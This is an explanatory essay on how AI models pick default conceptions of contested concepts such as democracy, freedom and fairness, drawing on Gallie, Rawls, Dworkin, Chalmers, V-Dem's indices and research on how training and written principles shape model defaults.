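# Which conception of a contested concept an AI model should adopt by default

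## Concepts, conceptions and defaults

Democracy, freedom and fairness are contested concepts. Nearly everyone agrees that they matter, but competent speakers still disagree about what they are. Users often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude whether a country is democratic or a pay scheme is fair, and the model has to rely on some understanding of the word to reply. Most users never specify one, so the model's developers face the question of which understanding it should use by default.

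For example, three colleagues who worked 50, 30 and 20 hours on a freelance job might ask an assistant to split the 9,000 dollar payment fairly. Equal shares give each of them 3,000 dollars, while shares in proportion to hours give 4,500, 2,700 and 1,800. The assistant can't yet calculate shares by need, because nobody has told it who has debts, children or another income. The colleague who worked 50 hours would get 1,500 dollars less from equal shares than from shares by hours, and arithmetic can't settle which split is fair. An assistant that replies with only one set of figures has therefore chosen one conception of fairness over the others.

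Philosophers have a pair of terms for what is going on. The *concept* of fairness is the idea that the three colleagues share, roughly that each should get what is due to them and that nobody should come out ahead for an arbitrary reason. A *conception* is one worked-out account of what that requires, such as equal shares, or shares by need. The colleagues can hold three conceptions and still have one concept in common, which is why they are arguing with each other and not just using the same sound for different things. (The philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that for some concepts this kind of argument never ends.)

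### What is left when nobody gives instructions

Three parties can tell an assistant which conception to use. The developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model and publishes a behaviour document, a statement of how the model should act. A deploying company, such as a payroll firm, builds the model into its product and adds standing instructions that the user usually cannot see. The user types the request.

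OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then the deploying company's instructions, then the user's, and last come "guidelines" that context alone can override. In OpenAI's example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to override the guideline against swearing. OpenAI replaced that version in October 2026, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the ranking fundamentally the same. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement of Anthropic, "operators" (the deploying companies) and users, though not a strict hierarchy.

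Any of the three could settle the 9,000-dollar question. The user could write "by hours", or the payroll firm could have a standing rule, but usually neither has said anything. Askell and colleagues define Claude's default behaviours as how it behaves "absent other instructions". Similarly, a model's *default* for a contested word is what it does when neither the user nor the deploying company has said which conception to use.

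A model has a default conception even if its developer never chose one. It produces some output for any input, and its training makes some outputs more likely than others. If a model is given the three colleagues' request a hundred times and divides the money by hours in ninety of them, division by hours is its default. In *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026) raise the same concern about researchers who write about justice without explaining what they mean by it. They write that "some conception fills the gap by default", and that the result risks being parochial.

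Developers write some defaults down. OpenAI gives the example of whether a model asked for code should explain its work or just deliver something that runs. The model could try to derive the answer from general principles each time, but OpenAI considers that impractical, and it makes the model less predictable. That is a decent argument for written defaults on questions that developers anticipate. For situations that the model's instructions "don't explicitly address", OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 revision, appeals to the model's good judgment. Deciding on a fair split among three freelancers may well be one of those situations.

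If the assistant proposes a split of 4,500, 2,700 and 1,800 dollars without mentioning that other people would divide the money differently, it has made a *silent choice*, meaning that its answer relies on one conception and doesn't indicate that there are others.

### Democracy

The most systematic list of rival conceptions of democracy comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on thousands of country experts to rate political systems. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, start from the position that there is no consensus on what democracy means "beyond a vague notion of rule by the people". They then separate five conceptions that they think they can measure:

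- **Electoral.** Periodic elections make rulers responsive to citizens. Clean voting, wide suffrage, free association and free expression all count towards this.
- **Liberal.** The law, the courts and other checks on the executive protect individuals and minorities, including against the majority.
- **Participatory.** Citizens take an active part in politics between elections too, through civil society organisations and direct votes.
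- **Deliberative.** Decisions come out of respectful, reasoned discussion aimed at the public good, as opposed to coercion, emotional appeals or narrow interests.
- **Egalitarian.** People of all social groups can actually use their political rights. The QoG Institute's *Egalitarian democracy index*, a catalogue entry for V-Dem's measure, names three conditions: equal protection of rights across groups, an equal distribution of resources, and equal access to power.

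Coppedge and colleagues found two further principles in the literature. The majoritarian principle is that the majority must be able to carry out its will, and the consensual principle is that the majority must not disregard political minorities. The researchers could not find a defensible way to measure these two principles fully, and they concede that a reasonable scholar could count five, six or seven principles.

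The five are not fully independent rivals. Coppedge and colleagues refuse to call a regime without elections democratic in any sense, so they build the electoral score into the other four. Write *P* for a country's electoral score and *C* for its score on the additional component (liberal, egalitarian and so on), both running from 0 to 1. The combined index is

$$0.25\,P^{1.585} + 0.25\,C + 0.5\,P^{1.585}\,C$$

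The project chose the exponent 1.585 so that a country with a middling electoral score of 0.5 and a perfect score on the extra component would score 0.5 overall. The last term raises the scores of countries that do well on both components.

Suppose a country has excellent elections (*P* = 0.9), strong courts (a liberal component of 0.9) and very unequal access to power (an egalitarian component of 0.2). Its electoral score is 0.90, its liberal score about 0.82 and its egalitarian score about 0.35. A model asked whether this country is a democracy could accurately answer anywhere from "clearly" to "hardly", depending on the conception it uses. V-Dem describes the five indices as measuring a country's overall level of democracy "according to different definitions of democracy".

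Real headline figures also depend on the conception used. Democracy Without Borders, a campaigning organisation, reports V-Dem's 2026 estimates that 26 percent of the world's population live in democracies and only 7 percent in liberal democracies. V-Dem also classes India, which journalists and politicians routinely call the world's largest democracy, as an autocracy. So agreeing on a conception doesn't settle which countries count as democracies, since people who all care mainly about elections can still disagree about how clean the elections have to be.

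V-Dem's list is a good working inventory, but some scholars doubt that the project still treats its five conceptions evenly. Hugo Bonin reviewed 2,401 articles for *How political science learned to stop worrying and love liberal democracy* and found that political scientists increasingly take "liberal democracy" as given. Twelve of the 16 most-cited political science articles published after 2015 treat it that way. Bonin also cites the political scientist Jonas Wolff's observation that from 2017 V-Dem shifted from mapping varieties of democracy towards defending one of them.

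### Freedom

Isaiah Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, mentioned more than two hundred recorded senses of "freedom" and discussed two. *Negative liberty* is the absence of interference, so a person is free to the extent that others do not stop them from doing what they otherwise could. *Positive liberty* is self-mastery, so a person is free to the extent that they control their own life. Berlin called these "concepts", but they fit the definition of conceptions given above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) describes them as "rival, incompatible interpretations of a single political ideal".

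The encyclopedia gives the example of a driver who turns left and then right through an empty town. Nobody blocks the road or gives orders, so the driver is free on the negative conception. But the driver is a smoker who is desperate to reach the tobacconist before it closes, is about to miss an important train as a result, and badly wants to be rid of the craving. On the positive conception, the driver is therefore not free.

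A third conception of freedom is the absence of domination, which the philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to revive. The usual illustration is a slave whose kind master never interferes but could do so at any time, on a whim. For Pettit, the master's unchecked power is already a loss of freedom for the slave, whether or not the master ever uses it.

A user might ask an assistant whether a ban on cigarettes makes smokers less free. On the negative conception it does, more or less by definition. On the positive conception it might make some of them freer, if it helps them do what they themselves want to do. (Berlin's great fear was that governments would use this argument to coerce people in the name of their "real" selves.) If freedom is the absence of domination, the answer depends largely on whether the smokers have any effective control over the government that passed the ban. The assistant's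 political conclusion would therefore depend mostly on which conception it chose, and very little on facts about cigarettes.

Even people who share a conception can disagree about how to apply it. Berlin considered whether a man is unfree if he is too poor to buy a loaf of bread that no law forbids him to have. In Berlin's view, that depends on whether one blames the man's poverty on arrangements that other people have made, and so on a theory about the economy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many later defenders of negative liberty argue more directly that a lack of money makes people less free, because somebody will interfere if they try to leave a shop with a jacket they can't pay for.

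### Fairness

Four conceptions of fairness matter most for what assistants do.

*Formal equality* treats people the same whatever group they belong to. Equal shares and a single hourly rate for everyone both satisfy it, so it does not settle how to divide the 9,000 dollars. It does rule out paying one colleague a lower rate because of sex or religion. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka point out more generally that impartiality, the idea that similar cases deserve similar treatment, does not imply that everyone should receive the same share.

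Under *equal opportunity*, fairness depends on whether all three colleagues had a real chance to take on 50 hours. If the one with 20 hours wanted more and the others kept the work to themselves, then paying by hours carries that earlier unfairness over into their pay.

Under *desert*, people get what they have earned. Hours are only one measure of this, though the obvious one because the request mentions them. The colleague with 20 hours may have won the client or done the difficult part. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka call this conception "achievement" and distinguish accounts that measure it by the market from accounts that measure it by a community's own values.

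Distribution by *need* gives more to those who lack more. It also has different versions, which disagree about who decides what a person needs. According to Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka, socialists usually have the collective assess each individual's needs, "social justice" accounts let groups state their own, and utilitarians try to measure need impersonally.

Their map has six conceptions of justice, which don't match these four neatly. For example, it puts John Rawls's theory of equal basic rights under achievement, with being human as the qualification. That is surprising, because Rawls denied that shares should follow moral desert. Any such list depends partly on how one divides the concept. The four above are useful because they lead to different answers to ordinary requests, as most of them do for the freelancers' request.

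### Three situations and five policies

A model can encounter a contested word in three situations. Sometimes the user asks what the word means, as in "What is fair pay?" The answer then states a conception, which the user can see and object to. More often the user asks a question that uses the word, such as "Was it fair that I only got 1,800 dollars?" The answer is then a verdict that relies on a conception, which an attentive reader may or may not be able to identify. And sometimes the model applies the word in a task, such as dividing the 9,000 dollars and filling in the payment forms, or sorting 180 countries into democracies and non-democracies for a spreadsheet. The user gets figures or labels, and people who later open the spreadsheet may never see the conversation that produced it.

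A model has less room to avoid choosing a conception as it moves from defining a concept to giving a verdict to acting. A definition can list several conceptions and a verdict can be conditional ("if you think pay should follow hours, yes"), but a payment form requires one amount per person. A test in one situation is therefore weak evidence about how the model will behave in another. A model could list all four conceptions of fairness when asked for a definition and still always divide money by hours worked.

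Developers have five candidate policies for the default. The model can use a neutral definition, meant to be acceptable to people who disagree about the values at stake. It can follow common usage, the conception that most speakers of the language, or most members of some public, apply. It can flag the dispute, telling the user that the word has rival conceptions and how the answer depends on them. It can adopt the user's conception, based on what they say, ask for or evidently believe. Or, when the task requires a single conception, it can commit to one.

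## What makes a concept contested

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, contrasted two kinds of argument about a picture. If two people disagree about whether it is painted in oils because one of them hasn't noticed that it is in tempera, a closer look at the paint will end the argument. But they may agree about exactly how it was painted and still disagree about whether it is a work of art, because they have different ideas of what art is. Gallie wanted to know why arguments of this second kind never seem to end, and whether the people who continue them are being unreasonable.

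### A championship without a scoreboard

Gallie explained his answer with an invented sport, similar to skittles, in which each team has its own style of bowling. One relies on speed, another on direction, and others on swerve or spin, although nobody can bowl with speed and no direction. The sport has no points, referees or season. The champions are the team that plays best, and the supporters work out among themselves which team that is by watching, arguing and cheering.

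At any moment, everyone can see which team has the largest and loudest following. Supporters of the other teams keep calling their own side "the champions", or perhaps "the true champions", and try to convert people because they sincerely believe that their team plays best. So they are arguing about both who is winning and what good play is. *When I say … essentially contested concept* (Bowker and Atkinson, 2026) still opens with this example.

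Gallie thought that art, democracy, social justice and "a Christian life" work like this championship. He called them *essentially contested concepts*, meaning that their proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses".

### Seven conditions, tried on democracy

He set seven conditions. The concept has to be *appraisive*, so that applying it credits something with a valued achievement. Democracy passes easily. Gallie reported that many people thought it had become the supreme term of political praise over the previous 150 years. (Later writers have added that terms of condemnation, such as "genocide", attract the same kind of argument.)

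Two related conditions are that the achievement must also be *internally complex* and that people must be able to describe it in rival ways by ranking its parts differently. Gallie named three parts of democracy: the majority's power to choose and remove governments, the equal chance of all citizens to reach political leadership, and continuous participation in political life. He refused to put elections first. He thought a society with very equal access and lively participation might get a responsive government without competing parties, and he called the usual western insistence on elections "confused". V-Dem's researchers take the opposite view when they build the electoral score into all their other indices, and on Gallie's account their formula is another position in the dispute.

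The concept has to be *open*, meaning that new circumstances can change what counts as the achievement in ways nobody can specify in advance. People expect more or less of a democracy as conditions change. In the late nineteenth century, many people called a country democratic even if it did not let women vote, but hardly anyone would now.

Each side must *recognise* that others dispute its use of the word, and must have some grasp of their criteria. Gallie thought this "hardly requires discussion" in the case of democracy. That seems too quick, because plenty of people say "democratic" without any idea that others mean something else by it. But the condition does fit some cases well. Augusto Pinochet called his regime in Chile a "protected democracy", a label that makes sense mainly as a reply to people who were calling it a dictatorship.

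Those five conditions define an essentially contested concept, but Gallie saw that they would also fit two groups who have confused two separate ideas under one word. The speed team and the spin team, for example, might be playing different games. To rule out such cases, he also required an *exemplar*, an original example whose authority all sides accept and from which they all derive their use of the word. For democracy, he proposed a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, and noted that many movements claim to draw on the French Revolution.

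Finally, it must be plausible that the *competition does some good*, by keeping the original achievement alive or developing it as well as circumstances allow. Gallie declined to say whether democracy meets this condition. He admitted that arguing over the concept might only make conflicts between nations worse, and said that predicting this was not a philosopher's job. So democracy, probably his best-known example, meets all his conditions only if we read the last one generously.

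For social justice, by contrast, he could find only two rival descriptions in popular use. In one, people of merit receive what they are due. In the other, people co-operate to provide the necessities of a worthwhile life and share what they produce so that everyone who co-operates can have such a life. The freelancers with 9,000 dollars to divide could easily favor either description. He thought any decent moral education teaches both.

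### Endless and still rational

Nobody will ever win the argument, because the supporters have no general principle for deciding whether the speed team has done more with speed than its rival has done with direction. The concept is also open, so tomorrow's match may reveal virtues in a team that nobody has noticed yet. Scientists have rival theories too, but they share methods for choosing between them, and Gallie observed that most scientific theories are eventually defeated outright.

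Gallie used the case of a single waverer to argue that the supporters are really reasoning, even though their disagreement can look like a difference in taste. The waverer narrowly prefers the direction team. Then the speed team plays a match that shows, more clearly than before, something the waverer already admired in the original style of play, and the waverer changes sides. Most supporters of the direction team stay where they are, but the match bothers them, and they now expect their own team to respond. Supporters of more distant teams are a little less bothered. All of them can recognise the match as a reason, but it is decisive only for someone who started where the waverer did.

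In a political version, someone thinks democracy is mostly about clean elections but has some sympathy for the view that it is about equal access to power. They read about a country with clean elections where every prime minister for a century has come from the same four families. They may reasonably decide that they only ever valued elections as a way of sharing power, and stop calling the country democratic. A firm believer in the electoral conception won't follow them, but should feel some pressure to explain why the same families have held the office for so long.

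So evidence and argument can change people's minds rationally without bringing them all to agree. Gallie rejected the assumption that a dispute is only rational if it could end in universal agreement. He thought this assumption suited science but not politics, religion or art. He conceded that logic can't explain why speed appeals to one person and spin to another, and that this takes psychology or history. He also pointed out that the waverer would not be justified in switching if they could stay uncommitted indefinitely. Often they can't, and neither can an assistant that has to enter three amounts in a payment form.

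### Does fairness have an exemplar?

The exemplar has drawn more criticism than any other part of the theory. The philosopher Ernest Gellner complained that it implicitly brings back a perfect, undisputed version of the concept behind the disputed ones. The political theorist Michael Freeden similarly objected that it presumes a correct position from which everyone else has strayed. But if the exemplar is something as loose as a long tradition of revolt, it is hard to see why all sides would accept its authority.

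Fairness is a clear example of the difficulty. People who argue about fair pay don't look back to an original fair society, and the three freelancers aren't arguing about how best to follow an original split. Gallie named no exemplar for social justice.

One way to repair this account is to replace the single exemplar with a set of standard cases. Steven Lukes did this for the concept of power, where everyone accepts that a master has power over slaves. Fairness also has many standard cases, including clear examples of unfairness such as a judge who takes a bribe or a teacher who marks pupils down out of dislike. If someone said the bribed judge was perfectly fair, people would wonder whether that person knew what the word meant.

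Waldron, in *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?*, suggested replacing the exemplar with a shared problem. He could find no exemplar of the rule of law, only the question, which has occupied people for 2,500 years, of how law can rule when human beings have to make, interpret and enforce it. The separation of powers is one proposed answer and strict written rules are another. Disputes about fairness also share a problem. The freelancers earned 9,000 dollars together, and the amounts they could each reasonably claim add up to more than that. The exemplar condition as originally stated fails for fairness, but either revision serves its purpose of showing that the people arguing have a common subject.

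The rule of law also shows that a concept can be contested in one part and settled in another. Jurists have listed the qualities of good laws, such as being public, intelligible and not retroactive. Their lists differ slightly, but Waldron treats them as versions of much the same conception. The serious disagreement is about how to stop officials from ruling in the law's place, especially whether powerful judges help prevent this or contribute to it. A model could therefore say without qualification that secret laws violate the rule of law, but it would need more care with a question about an assertive supreme court.

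### What "essentially" adds

Waldron insists that calling a concept "essentially contested" means that the dispute is at the concept's core, not at its edges. Many writers instead use "essentially" for emphasis, to mean "very hotly contested". Waldron searched American law reviews and found 43 terms that somebody had described as essentially contested, among them bankruptcy, motherhood and textuality.

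John Gray, a political philosopher, asked whether a contest that nobody can win is a contest at all. People who argue about democracy think their own account is correct, not just one among many. Waldron replied that a participant can hold a firm view and still hope only to improve the argument rather than win it. He advises philosophers who find this deflating to accept it.

Disputes about a concept may come from the concept itself or from the people using it. In an exchange about power, K. I. Macdonald accused Lukes of blaming the concept for disputes that really came from the speakers' different values. Clarke discussed this exchange in *Eccentrically Contested Concepts* (1979) and separated two claims that writers often confuse. A concept is contested if people argue about it, and contestable if something in the concept itself generates the arguments.

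Several later writers agree with Macdonald. *What Do We Mean by Democracy?* attributes the endless argument over democracy to political practices rather than the concept itself, and *Essential Contestants, Essential Contests* (2017) recommends studying the contestants, especially social movements. In *After Essentially Contested Concepts*, Pennanen (2012) argues that people fight over these words because they are defending their ways of life and their sense of who they are.

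A developer choosing a default needs to know only that competent speakers now disagree about central cases. Gallie's stronger claim, that the dispute will never end, is a prediction that nobody can check. It would matter to a developer who hoped to wait until philosophers had settled what fairness is, but that wait is likely to be very long even if Gallie is wrong.

Political scientists who have reassessed the seven conditions recommend using them as a checklist for examining a dispute rather than a hypothesis that one failed condition would refute. They also found that scholars of democratisation have co-operated more than the championship analogy suggests. Joseph Schumpeter defined democracy as competition for votes. Robert Dahl expanded this into a detailed list of procedures and called the result "polyarchy", keeping "democracy" for an ideal that no country reaches. Guillermo O'Donnell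 later added equality before the law. So the public can dispute a word's meaning even when it is stable enough for scholars in one field to work with.

### Whether anything goes

If no use of "democracy" is the correct one, perhaps every use is as good as any other. Clarke thought the theory implied this, and that one person's eccentric usage would become as valid as anybody else's. Gray had a similar fear. Pennanen also concludes that the theory leads to an objectionable relativism, but grants that the text is ambiguous enough to read otherwise.

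Not every use of a contested concept is equally defensible. Waldron points out that some statements about democracy are false, such as that it is a living animal or that a private event in one person's life can be democratic. Christine Swanton, who wrote a book on the concept of freedom, argued that some conceptions of a contested concept are better than others. Even if there is no general principle for ranking conceptions, there may still be reasons for preferring one.

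But Pennanen has a point, because the waverer's switch is justified relative to where the waverer started. Two people who start with very different views could both reason impeccably and still end up far apart, and the theory would give no grounds for calling either of them mistaken. This is a limited relativism, since the theory rules out many answers but allows several.

### One concept and several conceptions

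John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin gave a simpler account, which distinguishes a concept from its conceptions. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls wrote that under the shared concept of justice, institutions are just when they draw no arbitrary distinctions between people in assigning basic rights and duties, and when their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims. Nearly everyone can accept this concept because it leaves open which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. People who answer those questions differently hold different conceptions of justice.

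Dworkin's example is a father who tells his children not to treat other people unfairly. He has some cases in mind, but he wants the children to be fair in other cases too. If a child later convinces him that something he had thought fair was unfair, he can admit the mistake without changing the instruction. Telling them to settle every hard case by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism would have been a different kind of instruction, because it would have given them a particular conception of fairness. Like the father, a developer that tells a model only to "be fair" leaves it to supply the conception.

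Brun, in *Re-Engineering Contested Concepts*, accepts that this picture works for some disputes. Everyone agrees that to be enfranchised is to have the right to vote, and people then argue about whether sixteen-year-olds or foreign residents should have it. With freedom, the disagreement reaches the core that the two sides are supposed to share. Swanton showed that theorists disagree even about the form of the concept, namely whether "free" simply describes a person, relates a person to an obstacle, or also has to mention what the person is free to do. The last, three-part version is Gerald MacCallum's and is a leading candidate for a neutral definition.

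Brun also doubts that the core has to be there at the start. Michael Hardimon distinguished several concepts of race only after he had built a theory, partly from biology, that let him tell them apart. Instead of a core, Brun proposes a shared starting point of ordinary usage and common commitments. Two theorists might agree that Sweden is democratic, that North Korea isn't, and that voting has something to do with it, then develop quite different concepts of democracy without talking past each other. Bosworth is harsher in *What Even is the Concept / Conception Distinction in Political Philosophy?*, arguing that every attempt to find the one thing that unites the conceptions backfires.

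The objection is a good one against anyone who expects a definition that all sides accept. For example, fairness might be defined as giving each person what is due. A freelancer who wants equal shares because the three of them are friends may not be thinking about what anyone is due, but would still agree that it is unfair to pay somebody nothing for 50 hours of work. That is enough common ground for an argument. An assistant can therefore usually rely on cases that all sides agree on, but it can't assume that they share a definition.

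### "Taxation reduces freedom"

Suppose one person says taxation reduces freedom and another denies it. They might disagree about the facts, or they might only be using the word "freedom" differently.

In his 2011 paper *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for whether an argument is merely verbal. Both people restate their views without the disputed word or its close relatives. If they can find a sentence they still disagree about, and this disagreement was part of the original argument, then the argument was not merely verbal. If they can find none, it probably was. William James gave an example of a merely verbal dispute. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel keeps moving round the trunk, always on the opposite side from him, and people argue about whether he goes round the squirrel. Once they describe who was north of whom, and when, without using "go round",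 they have nothing left to argue about.

In the tax case, the first person might now say that officials take part of what people earn and punish those who refuse, so people can't do some things they otherwise could. The second might agree, and add that the money pays for schools and clinics, which let many people do things they otherwise couldn't. If the first accepts that too, and they agree about which taxes the government should levy, they were only arguing about the word. The first was using the negative conception of liberty, and the second something closer to the positive one.

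Usually they will still disagree. They may disagree about a fact, such as whether the clinics leave poorer people with more options. Or they may disagree morally, because the first person thinks it wrong to take one person's earnings to widen another's choices. Their dispute over the word "freedom" had combined these questions, and economic research can help answer only the factual one.

The test has limits because the replacement words may also be contested. For example, "what people earn" implies that the money was theirs before tax. Speakers can ban those words too, but Chalmers expected that for a few very basic words, perhaps including "ought", they would still disagree when they had no substitutes left.

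David Plunkett and Tim Sundell gave a different account in a 2013 paper on disagreement and evaluative language. In their view, people who agree on all the facts often keep arguing because they are negotiating how to use a word, which they call *metalinguistic negotiation*. In one of their examples, people argue about whether the racehorse Secretariat was a great athlete, although both sides know how fast he ran. Each side uses "athlete" in its own way, and by doing so presses the other to use it that way too.

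People have good reason to negotiate over the meaning of "freedom". In most political arguments, if a policy reduces freedom, its supporters have to justify it. Someone who says that taxation reduces freedom wants taxes to require this justification, while someone who denies it may want poverty to require it instead.

An obvious objection is that these two people believe they are arguing about freedom, not about the word "freedom". Plunkett and Sundell answer that speakers can negotiate how to use a word without being able to describe what they are doing. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a speaker's sincere denial no longer counts against it.

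The two accounts are compatible. The issue the speakers are negotiating can be stated without the banned word: "Governments have more to justify when they take people's income than when they leave people poor." One speaker accepts this claim and the other rejects it, so by Chalmers's test they have a real disagreement.

### Ambiguous, vague and manufactured disputes

Contested words are easy to confuse with words that have simpler problems, and the freelancers' request contains those too. "Dollars" is *ambiguous* if the client is in Toronto, because it could mean American or Canadian dollars, but one question will clear that up. "Hours worked" is *vague* because, although most hours clearly count or clearly don't, some are borderline, such as an hour of answering emails on a train. The three can agree on where to draw the line.

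"Fair" is contested because people disagree about its central cases. Waldron makes the comparison with colours, where some things are plainly blue, some plainly green, and only the ones in between cause doubt. Democracy is different. For some people the United States is as clear an example of a democracy as there could be. For others it is a poor example, because of its low turnout, the power of its judges and its treatment of the worst-off. Drawing a sharper line at the edge of the concept would not help them. (A contested word can have the simpler problems too. Gallie himself described these concepts as ambiguous to begin with and persistently vague.)

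And some disputes exist because somebody gains from them. Waldron wrote about Florida in 2000, where the campaigns of George W. Bush and Al Gore both kept appealing to the rule of law as they fought over the recount of a presidential election. Bush's side wanted the lawyers to go home, and Gore's wanted the courts to decide. Waldron accepts that the lawyers used the slogan when it suited them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein found it disturbing that how people had voted best predicted their opinion of the Supreme Court's final decision.

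A concept can have real content even when people use it cynically. Waldron argues that even cynical uses can leave the public with a better understanding of an ideal, because each side has to answer the other. So a selfish motive is weak evidence that a dispute is fake. A better test might be whether the speaker sticks to the same conception when it gives an unwelcome result. If a party considers recounts essential to democracy only when it is losing, it has not offered a conception of democracy, and a model listing the rival conceptions has no reason to include the party's view.

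### Three implications for a default

If Rawls and Dworkin are right, a contested question may have a best answer, and a default conception can be correct or mistaken. Developers should then look for the conception with the strongest arguments behind it, but it is hard to know when they have found it. Dworkin thought that hard legal questions have right answers, but as Waldron notes, he offered no method for establishing conclusively who has them right. A developer could believe that fairness has a best conception and still have little confidence that its model uses it.

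On the relativist reading of the championship, several conceptions survive criticism and none is privileged. It is then hard to defend a model choosing one silently, because it presents one of several equally good answers as the only one. This reading supports flagging the choice or following the user, but it offers no guidance when the user has declined to choose and the payment form still requires three numbers.

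Chalmers, Plunkett and Sundell all make the choice practical. On Chalmers's account, a model could adopt any clear meaning, say which one it is using, and address whatever disagreement remains. Plunkett and Sundell's account gives a reason for more care, because a model that tells millions of people that taxes reduce freedom is taking a side in a negotiation over how to use the word "freedom", whether or not its developer meant it to. The philosopher Norman Care used "practical closure" to mean settling a contested concept for the time being so that people can run their institutions. Some philosophers go further and revise concepts to suit a purpose.

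The practical view is probably the most useful of the three to a developer, because it doesn't require the other two to be false. A developer has to pick a conception for the task at hand whether they believe there is no best answer or believe there is one but can't identify it. They can at least ask what the answer is for. Dividing money by hours worked may be a sensible default for an invoice but a bad one for an inheritance.

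## How training and written rules give a model its default

If an assistant divides the freelancers' 9,000 dollars by hours 90 times out of 100, the causes mostly came before their request. The model learned from text in which people use "fair" in some ways more than in others. Raters then compared its answers, and its developer wrote principles for it. The payroll firm may have added instructions, and the language of the request may also matter. Experiments give evidence for some of these influences, though mostly for words other than "fair", and the rest are informed guesses.

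### The training text

A language model first learns to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous collection of text. Suppose that, in passages resembling the freelancers' request, 60 percent of writers divide the money by hours, 30 percent divide it equally and 10 percent do something else. A perfect predictor would give the three answers in the same proportions. At this stage the default is a kind of common usage, but it is the usage of people who write a lot, about things they found worth writing down. It omits what people do without writing about it, such as when three friends split a bill equally without discussion.

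When the model writes, developers usually make it favour its likelier continuations. One common method amounts to raising the probabilities to a power and rescaling them. Squaring turns 60, 30 and 10 percent into about 78, 20 and 2, and a model that always took the likeliest option would divide by hours every time. (Real models do this word by word, so the effect on whole answers is messier.)

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) found experimental evidence that training text can change how a model applies a contested term. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, they gave small language models extra training on left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media. The models' answers to a political questionnaire moved in the matching direction. After further training to detect hate speech, the left-leaning models were better at recognising it against groups such as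 Black people, and the right-leaning models were better at recognising it against white people and men. Training text probably affects how models apply "fair" too. But the experiment varied the slant of whole collections of text, so the narrower claim that the most frequent use of "fair" becomes the model's default is still a conjecture.

### What raters reward

The developer next shows raters pairs of answers, asks which is better, and trains the model towards the winners. A freelancer who wants to be paid tonight may prefer three figures to an explanation of four conceptions of fairness. If raters feel the same way, even slightly, the effect on the model can be large. In the standard mathematical treatment, training pushes the model towards giving an answer *y* with probability

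$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here *π₀* is the model before this stage, *r* is a score inferred from the raters' choices, and *β* sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour.

Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give one confident split or to explain the rival conceptions, and raters prefer the confident split 60 percent of the time. The usual scoring method turns that preference into a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With *β* at 0.1, a common setting, training to the theoretical end point would make the confident split nearly 58 times as likely as the explanation. It would make up about 98 percent of answers, although raters chose the explanation 40 percent of the time. This shows how a mild preference can become a near-universal default, but it is not a forecast, because developers generally stop well short of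 that end point.

Raters seem to prefer confident answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined data of this kind and found a bias against answers that expressed uncertainty. But an assistant that points out that people disagree about fairness may be sure of what it is saying, and raters could easily treat that differently from an admission that it doesn't know a country's capital. Developers can also ask raters to reward balance on political topics, which might produce a model that lists perspectives on abortion but still divides money without mentioning that people disagree about what is fair. It is therefore plausible that raters' preferences lead models to adopt a conception of fairness without saying so, but this evidence doesn't establish it.

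### Principles that need interpreting

Developers can also write down the principles they want a model to follow. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's original method, Constitutional AI, uses such principles in training. A model criticises a response in light of a randomly chosen principle, another copy revises the response, and the developer trains a new model on the revisions. In a second phase, a model judges which of two responses better fits a principle, and its judgments replace the choices of human raters.

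Whoever applies a principle has to interpret it. A model told to "minimize harm", He and colleagues point out, might count only physical harm, or emotional and reputational harm too, and might switch between the two unpredictably. A developer could define the word, but if the word is contested, people can disagree in the same way about the terms in the definition. In the section on upholding fairness in its February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI asked the model to be consistent and to treat similar cases equitably according to relevant factors. All three freelancers could accept that and still disagree about whether hours, need or friendship is the relevant factor. The word "equitably" doesn't help them, because it means nearly the same as "fairly". OpenAI could define "relevant" too, but that definition would also need interpreting.

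Models do give answers, so this regress has to stop somewhere, probably where the explicit guidance runs out and the model applies the last undefined word in the way it learned from text and raters. If so, a developer who writes "be fair" or "be unbiased" has mostly left the choice of conception to earlier stages of training. This is an inference from how training works, and it would be hard to test for any one word.

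In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one of several legitimate interpretations of a word, bypassing the argument people would normally have about it. They accept that people and institutions do this all the time. But when a court decides what "fair" means in a statute, the judges are identifiable and give reasons, and a higher court can overrule them. A model's reading of a principle usually has no identifiable author, and it affects everyone who uses the model.

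### Five judges and 56 rules

He and colleagues measured how far models disagree when they apply such principles. They took 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude and rewrote them as requirements. For example, an instruction to choose the response that most supports freedom and equality became a rule that the response "must support" them. Five openly available models, made by Alibaba, Meta and Google, then judged whether the responses in real chatbot conversations complied. The researchers tested all 56 rules on 1,000 conversations and the five most disputed rules on 5,000.

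For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of these rules, this happened in more than 85 percent of conversations. One required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and the other required it to clearly recognise a right to equality, "fair treatment" and protection against discrimination.

The figure of more than 85 percent doesn't show how much the judges disagreed, because one dissenter out of five is enough to count as disagreement. The verdicts could have been close to random, since five judges tossing coins would disagree in 94 percent of conversations by the same measure, or one judge could just have been much stricter than the other four.

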